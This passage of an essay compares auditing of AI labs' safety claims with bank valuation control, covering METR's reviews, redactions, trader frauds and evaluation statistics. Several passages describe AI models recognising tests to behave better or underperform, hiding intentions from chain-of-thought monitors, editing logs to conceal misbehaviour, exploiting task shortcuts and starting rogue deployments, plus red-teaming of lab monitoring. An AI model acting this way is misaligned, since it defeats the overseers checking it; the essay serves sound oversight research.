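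This is still better than relying on Anthropic's judgement. METR disclosed the redactions and published a table describing the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In an earlier review, of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, METR (2026) judged the company's redactions by their scope, justification, balance and materiality. Balance seems the most important of these for an outside reader, because a lab that removes only the bad news gives the public a false picture rather than just less information. Only someone who has read both versions can tell whether a lab has done this.

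Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also cancelled one of METR's checks midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR had planned to examine how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR told readers about the cancellation, but it could not insist on finishing the check.

Labs do have secrets to protect, and every outsider with access is another possible leak, because attackers who can't break into a lab might well try its auditor. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models and run up a large bill. In May, others had probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it regarded both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

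Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the lab's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having AI summarise what nobody can share directly. They would publish a redacted report and send the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Sending the full report to a regulator would have helped in November, because the regulator could have read Anthropic's forecasts, which competitors have no need to see, and said whether METR's conclusion followed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz backs a more forceful version, in which Congress would subpoena the full assessment from Anthropic.

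### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

An audit does little good if the lab ignores it, even if the auditors had perfect access. In November 2026 the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* tried to measure how often companies respond. The researchers collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports that governments, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They judged that 211 of the findings were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might indicate a credible safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks.

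Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a public statement in which the company described a specific and proportionate fix, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and credited the outside finding. They found none for 154 of the 179, or 86%.

Some of the 154 probably led to changes. A company might fix a fault quietly, or its own staff might have found the same fault first, and the study would count either case as no response. The 86% therefore shows that outsiders usually can't find out whether a company acted on a warning, not that companies ignored that share of the warnings. An evaluation that leads to a silent repair gives the public no more reason to trust the lab than before.

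Governments did little to make up for this. The Belfer Center found a documented policy response to 40 of the 211 adverse findings, only one of which involved binding action. It compared evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal rules on responding to findings, fixing faults and checking the fixes could make companies' responses more consistent. Without such rules, an auditor who finds that a lab's filters don't work can publish the finding, but may have no right to test them again later.

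## The case that safety claims cannot yet be verified

An internal team and an outside auditor both have to check whether a lab's claims are true. On the most sceptical view, neither can do this yet, because the most important claims are too vague to disprove.

A trader's mark of $97 on a bond is wrong if nobody would pay $97 for it. It is much harder to know what would make a lab's claim that "the risk is low" wrong, because the lab may not have specified which harms it means, over what period, or how likely they would have to be before it stopped calling the risk low. If a lab estimates a 0.1% chance each month that its model causes a catastrophe, the chance over a year is about 1.2%, and a reasonable person could find the monthly figure low and the yearly one alarming.

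Even a precise safety claim can be nearly impossible to check. Suppose a lab puts the chance of a catastrophe within a year at 1 in 1,000, but the true chance is 1 in 100. A year without a catastrophe is 99.9% likely if the lab's estimate is right and 99% likely if the true chance is ten times higher, so such a year is only very weak evidence for the estimate. A bank that marks a bond at $97 and has to sell it at $94 learns much more about the accuracy of its valuation.

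Comparisons between models depend on who wrote the test, though they look easier to check. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) concedes that a model is "safer than its predecessor" only in the sense that it scored better on a set of tests somebody built. Suppose an old model gives bad answers to 4% of questions about self-harm and 2% of questions about drug doses, and a new model does the reverse. On a test with 800 self-harm questions and 200 drug questions, the new model gives 24 bad answers and the old one 36. With 200 self-harm questions and 800 drug questions, those totals are reversed, so a lab could truthfully report either result.

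### Evidence before verification

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing labs is "putting the cart before the horse". Cotra works at METR, one of the groups that would do the auditing, but was writing in a personal capacity. The essay is about loss-of-control risk, the danger that AI systems will undermine human control or seize it.

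Cotra argues that labs don't make structured, standardised claims about that risk, so an auditor has nothing definite to confirm or refute. There is also no agreed method for measuring it. When a model scores well on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training made it trustworthy or just taught it to do well on those benchmarks. Even forecasts a few months ahead are unreliable, because AI that improves AI might suddenly produce far more dangerous systems. And no lab has published a set of claims that covers all the important questions, so an auditor could confirm every published claim and still miss something serious.

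Cotra wants labs and outside investigators to produce far more evidence first, and to publish as much of it as they can. The investigators would work like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk and looking for ways to test them. METR's search of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run seems close to this approach.

If labs published the evidence for their safety claims, they could copy methods that work elsewhere. Competitors now face social and legal obstacles to sharing such details in private. Scientists outside the labs, who have less to gain from speed, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, since leniency is harder to detect when only a general conclusion is published.

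Giving evaluators access doesn't produce this evidence by itself. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to make evaluators' results useful now that key AI companies have promised them access. METR's staff could read every file at Anthropic and still not know which finding would make "low" the wrong rating.

Publishing the evidence is difficult too. Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff rule out complete openness. She notes that METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, described its methods but left out its prompts and code. Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment went much further. Published test questions can also end up in the next model's training data, so OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends private or newly written tasks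 where possible. A lab could publish the questions after retiring a test, but by then it may have replaced the model.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published five days after Cotra's essay, takes nearly the opposite approach and builds the evaluator's work around verifying or falsifying developers' claims. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) supplies the four claims the group is now examining at OpenAI. One of them, that no model has ever tried to subvert its developers during internal use, shows that a claim about loss of control can be falsifiable, since a single logged attempt would refute it. Cotra's complaint about coverage still applies, because none of the four claims addresses how much damage a model could do if it tried.

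### Letting others rerun the test

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose using scientific publishing, specifically the leading machine-learning conference NeurIPS, to make safety claims easier to check. They describe an "evidential inversion", in which labs release less material for checking a safety claim when more depends on it. Researchers can often get the questions behind an ordinary capability benchmark. But when a lab reports that outside testers found that its model gave no dangerous help with weapons, it almost never publishes the testing protocol or the reason for its threshold.

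Vishwarupe and colleagues separate descriptive claims, such as "the model refuses 94% of harmful prompts", from normative ones, such as "the model is safe enough to release". Their rules would apply to papers that use descriptive results to support normative claims. Authors would list each safety claim, the version of the model they tested, the test conditions and the remaining uncertainty.

By default, the authors would also publish the prompts, code and scoring rules so that anyone could repeat the test. If publishing them would be dangerous, a confidential panel of five to seven academics and government researchers would examine them instead. If even a panel couldn't see them, the authors could mention the claim as background but couldn't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold.

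In an invented example, safety training raises a model's refusal rate on a public set of weapons questions from 71% to 94%, and anyone can rerun that test. The model also reportedly stayed below a danger threshold on 2,400 secret prompts, a result the panel would check. Its record of 90 days of use without escalating incidents is mentioned only as context.

The best part of the proposal is that a lab that shows its evidence to nobody would have to claim less. But a conference controls only the papers people submit to it. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that labs want the prestige of peer review. That may be true of their research papers, but labs can still post risk reports on their own websites. The confidential panel would also start with at most five papers per conference. Rerunning a bad test produces the same bad answer, although outsiders who can see the questions are more likely to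 notice the problem.

### How accountants defined fair value

Accountants once had a milder version of this problem. Before 2006, US rules contained several definitions of fair value, with limited guidance scattered across many documents. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets US accounting standards, replaced them with a single definition in *Fair Value Measurements* (FAS 157). The standard defined fair value as an exit price, which is what a seller would get for the asset in an orderly sale to another market participant on the measurement date. The Journal of Accountancy said this quietly ended a long controversy over whether to use that price or the cost of buying a replacement.

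International rules used to define fair value as the amount for which knowledgeable, willing parties could exchange an asset. The IFRS Foundation's *Basis for Conclusions on IFRS 13 Fair Value Measurement* (2022) explains that this definition didn't specify whether the company was buying or selling, or on what date. IFRS 13, the international standard issued in 2011, replaced it with the same exit price that the American standard uses.

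The new wording gives a checker a rule to cite. Suppose a trader marks a bond at $97 when buyers would pay only $94, and explains that the bank intends to hold it until the price recovers. Under the IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 13 Fair Value Measurement*, the bank's intentions are irrelevant, because fair value depends on what other market participants would pay. Last month's sale price of $97 doesn't justify the mark either. The trader has to produce evidence that buyers would pay $97 today or change the mark.

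So far, this history supports the sceptics. The Financial Accounting Foundation's *Post Implementation Review Concludes Fair Value Accounting Standard Meets Its Objectives* (2014) found that FAS 157 generally achieved its purpose, though the foundation is FASB's parent body. But companies were already measuring fair value under earlier rules, without a perfect definition, and FAS 157 required no new fair value measurements. When the international board asked valuation experts to work through a sample takeover, it learned that the American exit price and its own older definition would rarely give different numbers.

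Waiting would also have taken years. FASB began work in June 2003. It finished a common version with the international board in March 2011, after the international board had received 388 letters in three consultations. If a major AI model came out every 110 days, about 26 would come out in that time.

Still, accountants started with more agreement than AI labs have now. Their older definitions already treated fair value as the price in an exchange, so people were arguing about the details of the same quantity. Two labs that both rate a risk as "low" may be estimating different things.

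### Checking positions that have no market

Prices are also harder to check than the contrast between prices and risks suggests. A bank's Level 3 positions have no quoted prices, but valuation control still checks their values. When FASB announced FAS 157, its project manager, Linda MacDonald, said that the value of rarely traded items should reflect a deal with a market participant, "not just the company's mark-to-model value". After trading fell sharply in many markets during the financial crisis, FASB (2009) confirmed that this objective stayed the same in such markets.

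IFRS 13 gives checkers plenty to examine when there is no price. A bank must use observable inputs as far as it can. It must apply its valuation method consistently and can change it only if the new result represents fair value at least as well. If it uses several methods, it must consider whether the range of results is reasonable.

The bank may also have to calibrate its model to a real trade. Suppose the $9 million it paid for the ten-year commodity option counts as fair value. Its model values the option at $10 million with a volatility of 25%, and each percentage point of volatility changes that value by $200,000. The bank could match the price by lowering its volatility assumption to 20%. If it keeps 25%, it has to make some other adjustment to close the $1 million gap.

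A verification team could treat a lab's risk report in much the same way. It could confirm the test results in the report and ask why the lab had dropped a test it used on the previous model. To check calibration, it could ask the authors to predict something they will soon be able to observe, such as how many jailbreaks a bug bounty will find in three months. If they predict five and outsiders find forty, the team has good reason to doubt their other estimates.

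Testing how well a lab predicts jailbreaks is a weaker check than a bank's calibration of its valuation model. The bank calibrates its model to the option it is trying to value, but a lab that predicts jailbreaks well could still be wrong about catastrophes. Level 3 positions, which are the hardest to value, are also a small part of a large bank's assets, whereas the safety claims that are hardest to check are often the ones that justify a release.

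### Three grades of safety claim

How much a verification team can do depends on the claim.

| Grade | Example | What the team can do | What it still won't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | "The model solved 12 of 100 hacking tasks" | Rerun the test | Whether the tasks resemble real attacks |
| Claim of absence | "The model can't break into a well-defended network" | Try to make the model do it | Whether someone with more skill or money would succeed |
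| Risk judgement | "The risk from misalignment is low" | Review the evidence and the argument | Whether the rating is right |

A team could check test scores today if it had the same version of the model, the same tasks and scoring rules, and the same harness (the software that gives the model its tools and memory). It would also have to read what the model did. In an example OpenAI gives, the raw results of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4 suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of its successes came from exploiting shortcuts, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours without them. A team that only reran the scoring software could have confirmed the wrong estimate. Matters of record, such as whether Anthropic's bioweapon filters were running, are even easier to check.

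No number of failed attempts can prove a claim of absence, such as a claim that no attack on a model will work, though one success refutes it. If a team's 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 3%, because at that rate all 100 would fail about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An attacker who made another 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

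A larger budget of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) can also reveal abilities that a smaller one misses. OpenAI notes that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends describing such results as a lower bound.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that evaluations also assume the lab has thought of all the relevant threats and that its test tasks are good stand-ins for real ones. It argues that regulation should require developers to halt development if they can't adequately justify such assumptions. As a more modest step, a verification team could now report what it tried, how much it spent and that it didn't find the ability, without certifying that the ability is absent. Even that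 report would be weaker evidence if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

A verification team can review a risk judgement but can't recompute it. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report and agreed that the risk was very low, it added a second judgement to Anthropic's. OpenAI's playbook doesn't try to resolve how outsiders should evaluate claims about misalignment. For now, a verification team should check the scores behind a rating of "low", try to refute claims that something is absent, and record whether it would have given the same rating. If the ratings differ, there may be no test to settle the disagreement, and the lab should publish both.

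## Whether the checker has evidence of its own

A second rating is useful only if the second assessor has evidence that didn't come from the first. Allfirst and the Bank of Montreal both employed people to check a trader's positions against outside prices, but in each bank the trader found a way to supply those prices himself, so the check wasn't independent.

### Exchange rates from the trader's computer

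Allfirst was a Baltimore bank owned by Allied Irish Banks (AIB). Its currency trader, John Rusnak, lost heavily on the Japanese yen around 1997 and hid his mounting losses until February 2002. AIB then commissioned an inquiry led by Eugene Ludwig, a former US bank regulator. Promontory Financial Group and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz set out its findings in *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks, p.l.c* (2002).

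Allfirst's policy was to value trading positions at rates obtained independently of the traders. In 2000 a risk control employee was building a spreadsheet to bring in daily rates from Reuters, the market data service. Rusnak said he needed to see the rates to stay within his risk limit, and suggested taking them from one of his own files. From then on the rates went from his Reuters terminal to his computer's hard disk, then to a database that the control staff used.

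A risk analyst found out in July 2000 and wrote in her notes, "This is a failed procedure". A colleague told her that Allfirst wouldn't pay $10,000 to give the back office, which processes and confirms trades, its own data feed. The following spring she and her successor obtained the spreadsheet. The cells for the yen and the euro, the currencies Rusnak traded most, were linked to his computer, bypassing Reuters. Allfirst didn't fix this until October 2001, and even then staff downloaded the rates at Rusnak's terminal.

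Nobody went back to check whether the trader had changed any rates. Internal auditors were reassured because his prices matched an independent source at the time of the fix. AIB's trading experts later discovered that he had manipulated the rates. He had apparently stopped in April 2001, at about the time the risk staff got the spreadsheet and before the comparison that reassured the auditors.

Rusnak's computer also supplied figures for the bank's main measure of his risk. The employee who was supposed to check that measure relied on a spreadsheet that included Rusnak's late-day trades, many of which Rusnak had invented. Rusnak used such trades on 52 of the 58 days investigators sampled, sometimes leaving the same one in place for three days in a row. Comparing the trades with the next day's records would have exposed the invented ones.

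Rusnak hid most of his losses with fictitious options, and used false rates mostly to keep the losses he reported within his limit. He would record selling an option to a bank in Tokyo or Singapore for, say, $10 million and buying another from the same bank for the same price, so no cash had to change hands. The option he had "sold" expired that day and disappeared from the books, which then showed Allfirst owning a $10 million option that didn't exist.

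Correct exchange rates wouldn't have exposed these options, because a correct rate still gives a value to an imaginary contract. A phone call to Tokyo would have exposed them, but the back office had stopped confirming the pairs because they involved no net payment and the calls meant working at night. In August 2000 auditors sampled 25 transactions to see whether the back office had confirmed them. Only one was a currency option, and it was genuine. Since about half of the 63 currency options on the books were false, checking one gave the auditors about an even chance of finding a false one, while checking five would have raised that to about 97% (1 − 0.5⁵).

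A back-office supervisor eventually noticed two trade tickets without confirmations, and in January 2002 he found that an employee was still not confirming such trades. He had the employee phone the Asian banks, which either had no record of the options or didn't trade them. Rusnak produced twelve written confirmations, which he had forged on his computer and kept in a file called "fake docs". He didn't come to work the following Monday.

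The loss came to $691.2 million, and more than half of it arose in 2001, after the analyst had written her note. Bushe reported in the Irish Echo that AIB dismissed six senior Allfirst managers. Rusnak pleaded guilty to bank fraud and received seven and a half years in prison and a lifetime ban from federally insured banks, according to The Irish Times' *US court formally sentences ex-trader Rusnak*. RTÉ's *Rusnak gets 7 years for Allfirst fraud* reports that he also had to repay $1,000 a month after his release.

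### A broker who repeated the trader's prices

David Lee traded natural gas options for the Bank of Montreal (BMO) in New York. Many would pay out only if gas prices moved a long way, and hardly anyone traded them. Lee valued his options with a model and chose its volatility figures himself. Twice a month, BMO's staff compared his valuations with quotes from brokers, mainly a firm called Optionable.

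The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that these quotes were Lee's own. In the "u-turn" scheme described in the SEC's *Complaint*, Lee emailed his prices to Optionable, which sent them as an independent opinion to BMO, the bank that was checking him. One Optionable employee retyped the prices and sometimes made errors. After Lee complained, the employee let him approve each list before it went to BMO.

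The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, reconstructed one such afternoon in its *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and Civil Monetary Penalties*. On 29 April 2005, Lee emailed his figures to Optionable at 1:59 p.m. At 3:56, an Optionable employee sent them back for him to confirm, and at 4:07 forwarded them to BMO.

Optionable's motive was the commission it earned on Lee's trades. By 2007, more than 40% of its annual brokerage revenue came from BMO, according to *Former CEO of Commodities Brokerage Firm Sentenced in Manhattan Federal Court* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, 2012).

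BMO had a separate risk unit, a written procedure, approved outside sources and a tolerance for differences, but the risk unit could see Lee's positions only through prices that he had written. The bank already knew the danger of mismarking, having dismissed its previous natural gas options trader for it in 1998.

From September 2006 the bank also used consensus prices, which pool estimates from many firms. The CFTC's figures show how far Lee's valuation was from each source:

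| 2006 | Gap from Optionable's quotes | Gap from first consensus service | Gap from second consensus service |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | $9.8 million | $100.1 million | Not yet in use |
| October | $17.8 million | $91.2 million | Not yet in use |
| November | $20.3 million | $133.8 million | $137.8 million |
| December | $17.6 million | $140.7 million | $137.2 million |

Optionable's quotes showed only 10% to 20% of the gap that the first consensus service found. The quotes did differ from Lee's marks, which probably made them more convincing. By November the two consensus services' figures were $4 million apart, and Optionable's was more than $113 million from either.

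BMO at first treated this as an honest disagreement. The SEC alleged that the bank essentially averaged the reserves implied by Optionable and by Totem, the consensus service, and so increased its reserve by only $13 million. Averaging makes sense when two sources are independent and imperfect, but here it gave Lee's own figures half the weight in deciding how much to correct his marks.

When the risk unit asked whether Optionable was using BMO's data, the broker's chief executive, Kevin Cassidy, falsely replied that "we go to several different market makers". In late March 2007 the unit demanded all the data behind the quotes, but Optionable didn't supply it. In April an accounting firm advised BMO to rely only on consensus services for positions like Lee's. His marks were higher than Totem's on 55 of the first 57 positions the bank examined.

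BMO also found that Lee's volatility figures differed from the consensus in the direction that suited his positions in 46 of 56 contracts. It put the odds of this happening by chance at about 1 in 1.6 million, the probability of at least 46 heads in 56 tosses of a fair coin. Volatilities for neighbouring months tend to move together, so the true odds were less extreme, but the pattern was still strong evidence against him.

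The bank reduced its revenue by C$680 million and lost another C$149 million closing out the positions. The SEC attributed C$432 million of the C$680 million to the quote scheme. The rest came from paired trades that Lee valued with a model even though exchange prices were available for one side of each pair.

Lee and Cassidy both pleaded guilty to criminal charges. Lee also accepted a trading ban and a $500,000 fine, announced in the CFTC's *New York Court Imposes $500,000 Fine and Other Sanctions* (2009). A judge sentenced Cassidy to 30 months in prison. Lee was still awaiting sentence in May 2013, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in New York Imposes a $1 Million Fine* (2013). Optionable's president, Edward O'Connor, agreed to pay $700,000 without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the SEC (2013).

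### A ladder of independence

A verification team or an outside auditor could make BMO's mistake at an AI lab without anyone lying to it. All it has to do is take its tasks, tools and scoring from the people it is checking. Four kinds of check, from the least to the most independent, look like this:

| Check | What the lab still supplies | What the check can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
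| Read the lab's report | All the evidence | Gaps and contradictions in the argument | Any wrong result the lab reports consistently |
| Rerun the lab's tests | Model, tasks, tools, prompts and graders | Miscounting, a lucky run, the wrong version of the model | Easy tasks and weak elicitation |
| Run new tests with the lab's tools | Model, tools, prompts and graders | Tasks that were too easy | Weak elicitation and faulty grading |
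| Run new tests with new elicitation and graders | The model | Most of these faults | A model that differs from the one the lab uses, or that recognises tests |

A grader is the person or software that decides whether the model succeeded. In the earlier example, the lab reports 12 successes on 100 hacking tasks, against a danger threshold of 25. The checker reruns the tests and gets 13. It then writes 100 new tasks, runs them with the lab's tools and gets 14. Next it builds its own tools, lets the model work for longer and gets 22. Finally, it also replaces the lab's grader, which had been missing about 30% of real successes, and gets 31. The first three checks put the model below the threshold, but they all used the lab's grader, and the first two also used the lab's elicitation.

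Lee's paired trades show the same problem with tools. The CFTC alleged that his model itself overvalued them, apart from the volatilities he falsified elsewhere. A checker who put accurate inputs into that model would still have got an inflated price.

How much elicitation can matter is disputed. Anthropic argued in its 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. METR thought the model might plausibly manage hour-long software tasks with much more expensive methods, such as taking a vote over 1,000 attempts. METR didn't think this made the model dangerous, partly because of the cost. But a given model may become cheaper to run, and a safety claim that depends on nobody spending much money should include the budget it assumes.

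The checker's elicitation can also be worse than the lab's, since the developers know their model better, which is a reason to repeat the lab's tests as well as invent new ones. When the two sides get different scores for a dangerous capability, they shouldn't average them the way BMO averaged its reserves. If one team gets the model to solve 12 tasks and another gets it to solve 31 without cheating, the model can solve at least 31.

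Outsiders often lack the access needed for the most independent checks. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. It divides access into three parts: the model itself, information about it, and time. An evaluator with the least access to the model can only send it questions and read its answers, while one with the most can also inspect its internal calculations and train it further. An evaluator restricted to the public version may also face usage limits and filters that hide what the model can do.

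Deep access doesn't guarantee independent evidence. An internal verification team could have access to every file in the company and still use the developers' testing software, because building a second set of tools would look wasteful. Allfirst's control staff used the same rates as Rusnak for a similar reason.

An AI system may even be able to alter the records people use to check it. An October 2026 entry in METR's *Updates* warns that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommends that the tools that record their actions be protected as security-critical infrastructure. If an AI agent can edit its own logs, a checker who reads those logs is in the same position as the staff who took their exchange rates from Rusnak's hard disk.

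METR has attacked such systems directly. In March 2026 it described how one of its staff had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents. In October it described a similar exercise at OpenAI, done with someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The testers found new vulnerabilities each time, without depending on the lab's opinion of how well its monitoring worked.

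### What METR could verify in October 2025

METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report consisted mostly of reading, though it was unusually thorough. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. It had its own measurements of how long a task the models could complete, but much of the remaining evidence came from Anthropic.

METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way meant to silently reduce a dangerous capability. Another was that training hadn't penalised the model for revealing bad intentions in its chain of thought. If it had, the model might have learned to keep such intentions out of its reasoning, and a monitor that reads the reasoning would miss them.

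Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR's question was useful even though only Anthropic could look up the answer. METR also asked how much more computing power had effectively gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. Anthropic provided an estimate and some of the method behind it, but METR couldn't directly verify the figure.

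The best part of the procedure was an attempt at a blind check. METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, so it could compare their accounts with those answers. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By publication METR had interviewed only one employee, and it found no substantial inconsistencies. A single interview has the same weakness as Allfirst's sample of one option. If half of the relevant staff knew of a problem and would mention it, one interview would miss it half the time, and five would miss it about 3% of the time.

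METR acknowledged that it had to assume Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and that its own practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review". Nothing suggests that Anthropic tried to do this. But BMO's risk unit also got a prompt, reassuring answer when it asked Optionable where its quotes came from. The unit learned more when it demanded the underlying data and didn't get it.

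METR relied more on its own tests for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make it highly robust. The companies still supplied the information about how they used and monitored their agents. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and METR says that its need for good relations with them affected how it designed the study.

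### No counterparty for a model

Somebody exposed Rusnak's fictitious options by phoning the banks that were supposedly on the other side. A real derivative has a counterparty that keeps its own record of the contract and would often have to post collateral if it accepted the wrong value. No second party has an equal and opposite stake in an AI model, so nobody else has to value it every day. Before release, perhaps nobody outside the lab has a copy.

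Counterparties are useful only if someone follows up on what they say. In March 2000, Citibank asked AIB whether Allfirst could cover a settlement of more than $1 billion. AIB made a discreet inquiry and learned that Citibank owed a larger sum in return, but it didn't ask why a small trading operation had positions of that size.

After a model's release, its users and independent testers provide some of this outside evidence. They can report a jailbreak or a failed benchmark, but no contract forces the lab to settle the disagreement. Their evidence also comes too late to affect the decision to release the model, and they may not have the version the lab uses internally.

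A lab could get a partial substitute by giving the same saved copy of a model to two teams that don't see each other's results. The teams would need different tasks and tools, and preferably different ideas about how to make a model misbehave, so that they don't miss the same problems. Similarly, BMO learned more from its second consensus service than it would have from another ten quotes from Optionable.

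### When a model recognises the test

Unlike a bond being priced by valuation control, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested. It may then behave better than it would in ordinary use, or perform worse on purpose if a high score would lead to restrictions.

That weakens the case for relying on agreement between checkers. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of ordinary tasks but in only 0.5% of those it suspects are tests, and it suspects 96% of tests. A tester would then observe misbehaviour in

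0.96 × 0.5% + 0.04 × 5% ≈ 0.7% of cases.

A second team with equally recognisable tests would also get about 0.7%, so the two results would almost match even though both understated the problem by a factor of seven.

Reading a model's reasoning may not show whether it recognized a test, because it might learn during training to spot tests without writing that down. In its 2025 review, METR thought Anthropic had overstated how confidently it could rule out an effect of test recognition on its results. METR recommended measuring how well models can tell tests from real use, especially after training them to tell the difference. That would at least give a checker some idea of how far to trust the other results.

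The obvious remedy is to use evidence that didn't come from a test. An internal verification team could examine a random sample of the ordinary work of the lab's AI agents and compare the rate of misbehaviour with the rate in tests. If the rate is 0.7% in tests and 5% in ordinary work, the tests aren't measuring what the lab thinks they are. This is work for insiders, because the records of what the agents did contain customers' data and company secrets. The team would still have to spot misbehaviour in real work, where nobody has specified beforehand what it would look like.

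### Blind reruns

Publishing the gaps between labs' results and blind reruns would largely show how much independent evidence is worth to a lab. To measure those gaps, the developers, the internal verification team and an outside evaluator would each test the same saved copy of a model. Each would send its results to a fourth party before seeing anyone else's. The lab would then publish every gap, not only the embarrassing ones.

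Such a comparison needs many tests. If each test has 100 tasks, a gap of five or six successes between two teams could easily be luck. Over 20 independent tests, the typical random error in the average gap would shrink to a little over one success, so it would be clear if the developers were consistently finding five fewer successes than the checkers.

Each checker should report one result with the developers' tools and another with its own. If the checker's result differs from the developers' only when it uses its own tools, the likely cause is weak elicitation. If the results differ even when the checker reruns the test with the developers' tools, somebody has probably miscounted, tested the wrong version or reported a lucky result.

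The pattern of gaps would also help a lab choose between an internal team and outside auditors. If all three sets of scores were close, the lab could reasonably save money by having auditors check only a small sample of the internal team's work. If the internal team's scores were always near the developers' and the auditors' were far from both, the internal team would look too much like Optionable. If the internal team and the auditors found the same large gap, the internal team would have shown that it can produce evidence of its own, at least about test scores. None of these results would show whether the model had recognised the tests, so the lab would still need the comparison with ordinary work.

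## Whether the checker can overrule the people it checks

Independent evidence does little good if the people who made the original claim can keep their figure despite it. In early 2012, valuation control staff at JPMorgan Chase had outside prices for a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the chance that companies will default. They still accepted valuations that understated the portfolio's losses by about half a billion dollars. The press called the portfolio's trader the "London Whale" because his trades were large enough to move the market.

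### The London Whale

The portfolio belonged to the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested about $350 billion of excess deposits. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the portfolio's net face value grew from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011 and reached $157 billion in the first quarter of 2012. Most of the contracts worked like insurance on a list of companies. Dealers quote the yearly cost of much of this insurance in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. By March, the office would gain overall if that cost fell.

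For most of January, the traders valued their contracts close to the midpoint between dealers' buying and selling prices. But the portfolio was losing money, and late in the month they began to choose more favourable prices within the dealers' range. Julien Grout, a junior trader, set the values each day with help from Bruno Iksil, who ran the portfolio. For five days in March, Grout also kept a spreadsheet of the difference between his values and the midpoint. Iksil told him that the situation was "getting idiotic". By 16 March the office had reported losses of $161 million for the year, but at midpoint prices the losses would have been $593 million.

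Four days later, Iksil had Grout report a loss of $43 million, the largest one-day loss of the year so far. They added a written warning that the portfolio's results lagged by $600 million to $800 million. The warning went in a daily report to about 20 people, including Ina Drew, who headed the office, and analysts in its valuation control group. Iksil's manager, Javier Martin-Artajo, had planned to explain the problem to Drew in person the next day, so he phoned Iksil to complain. The bank's later inquiry noted that traders sometimes used "lag" to mean that a position was doing worse than their theory predicted, so some readers may not have understood the warning.

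By the end of March, nearly every mark was at the edge of the dealers' range. The subcommittee published figures for 18 positions. Fifteen marks were at the most favourable price in the range, one was just inside it, one was beyond it and one was at the midpoint. (The subcommittee's own text counts 16 at the edge and none at the midpoint, which doesn't match its table.) The office had traded eight of these positions at about the same time, always at prices less favourable than its marks, and in seven cases the price was closer to the midpoint than to the mark. In these four, a lower figure meant a smaller loss:

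| Index contract (basis points) | Office's mark | Dealers' range | Midpoint | Office's own trade, 30 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US investment grade, 7-year | 88.00 | 88.00–91.00 | 89.50 | 90.00 |
| US investment grade, 10-year | 110.75 | 110.75–113.75 | 112.25 | 113.00 |
| European investment grade, 7-year | 119.75 | 123.25–131.25 | 127.25 | 129.00 |
| European investment grade, 10-year | 144.25 | 144.25–151.25 | 147.75 | 149.00 |

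It is hard to think of an honest reason to value a contract at 119.75 after trading it at 129.

### Why valuation control let the marks through

JPMorgan Chase had a valuation control group for each main business. Each group reported to that business's finance chief, who reported to the bank's finance chief. The checkers in the Chief Investment Office were therefore outside the traders' chain of command, but they answered to a senior manager of the unit whose results they checked. At each month-end, they calculated their own midpoint from outside prices.

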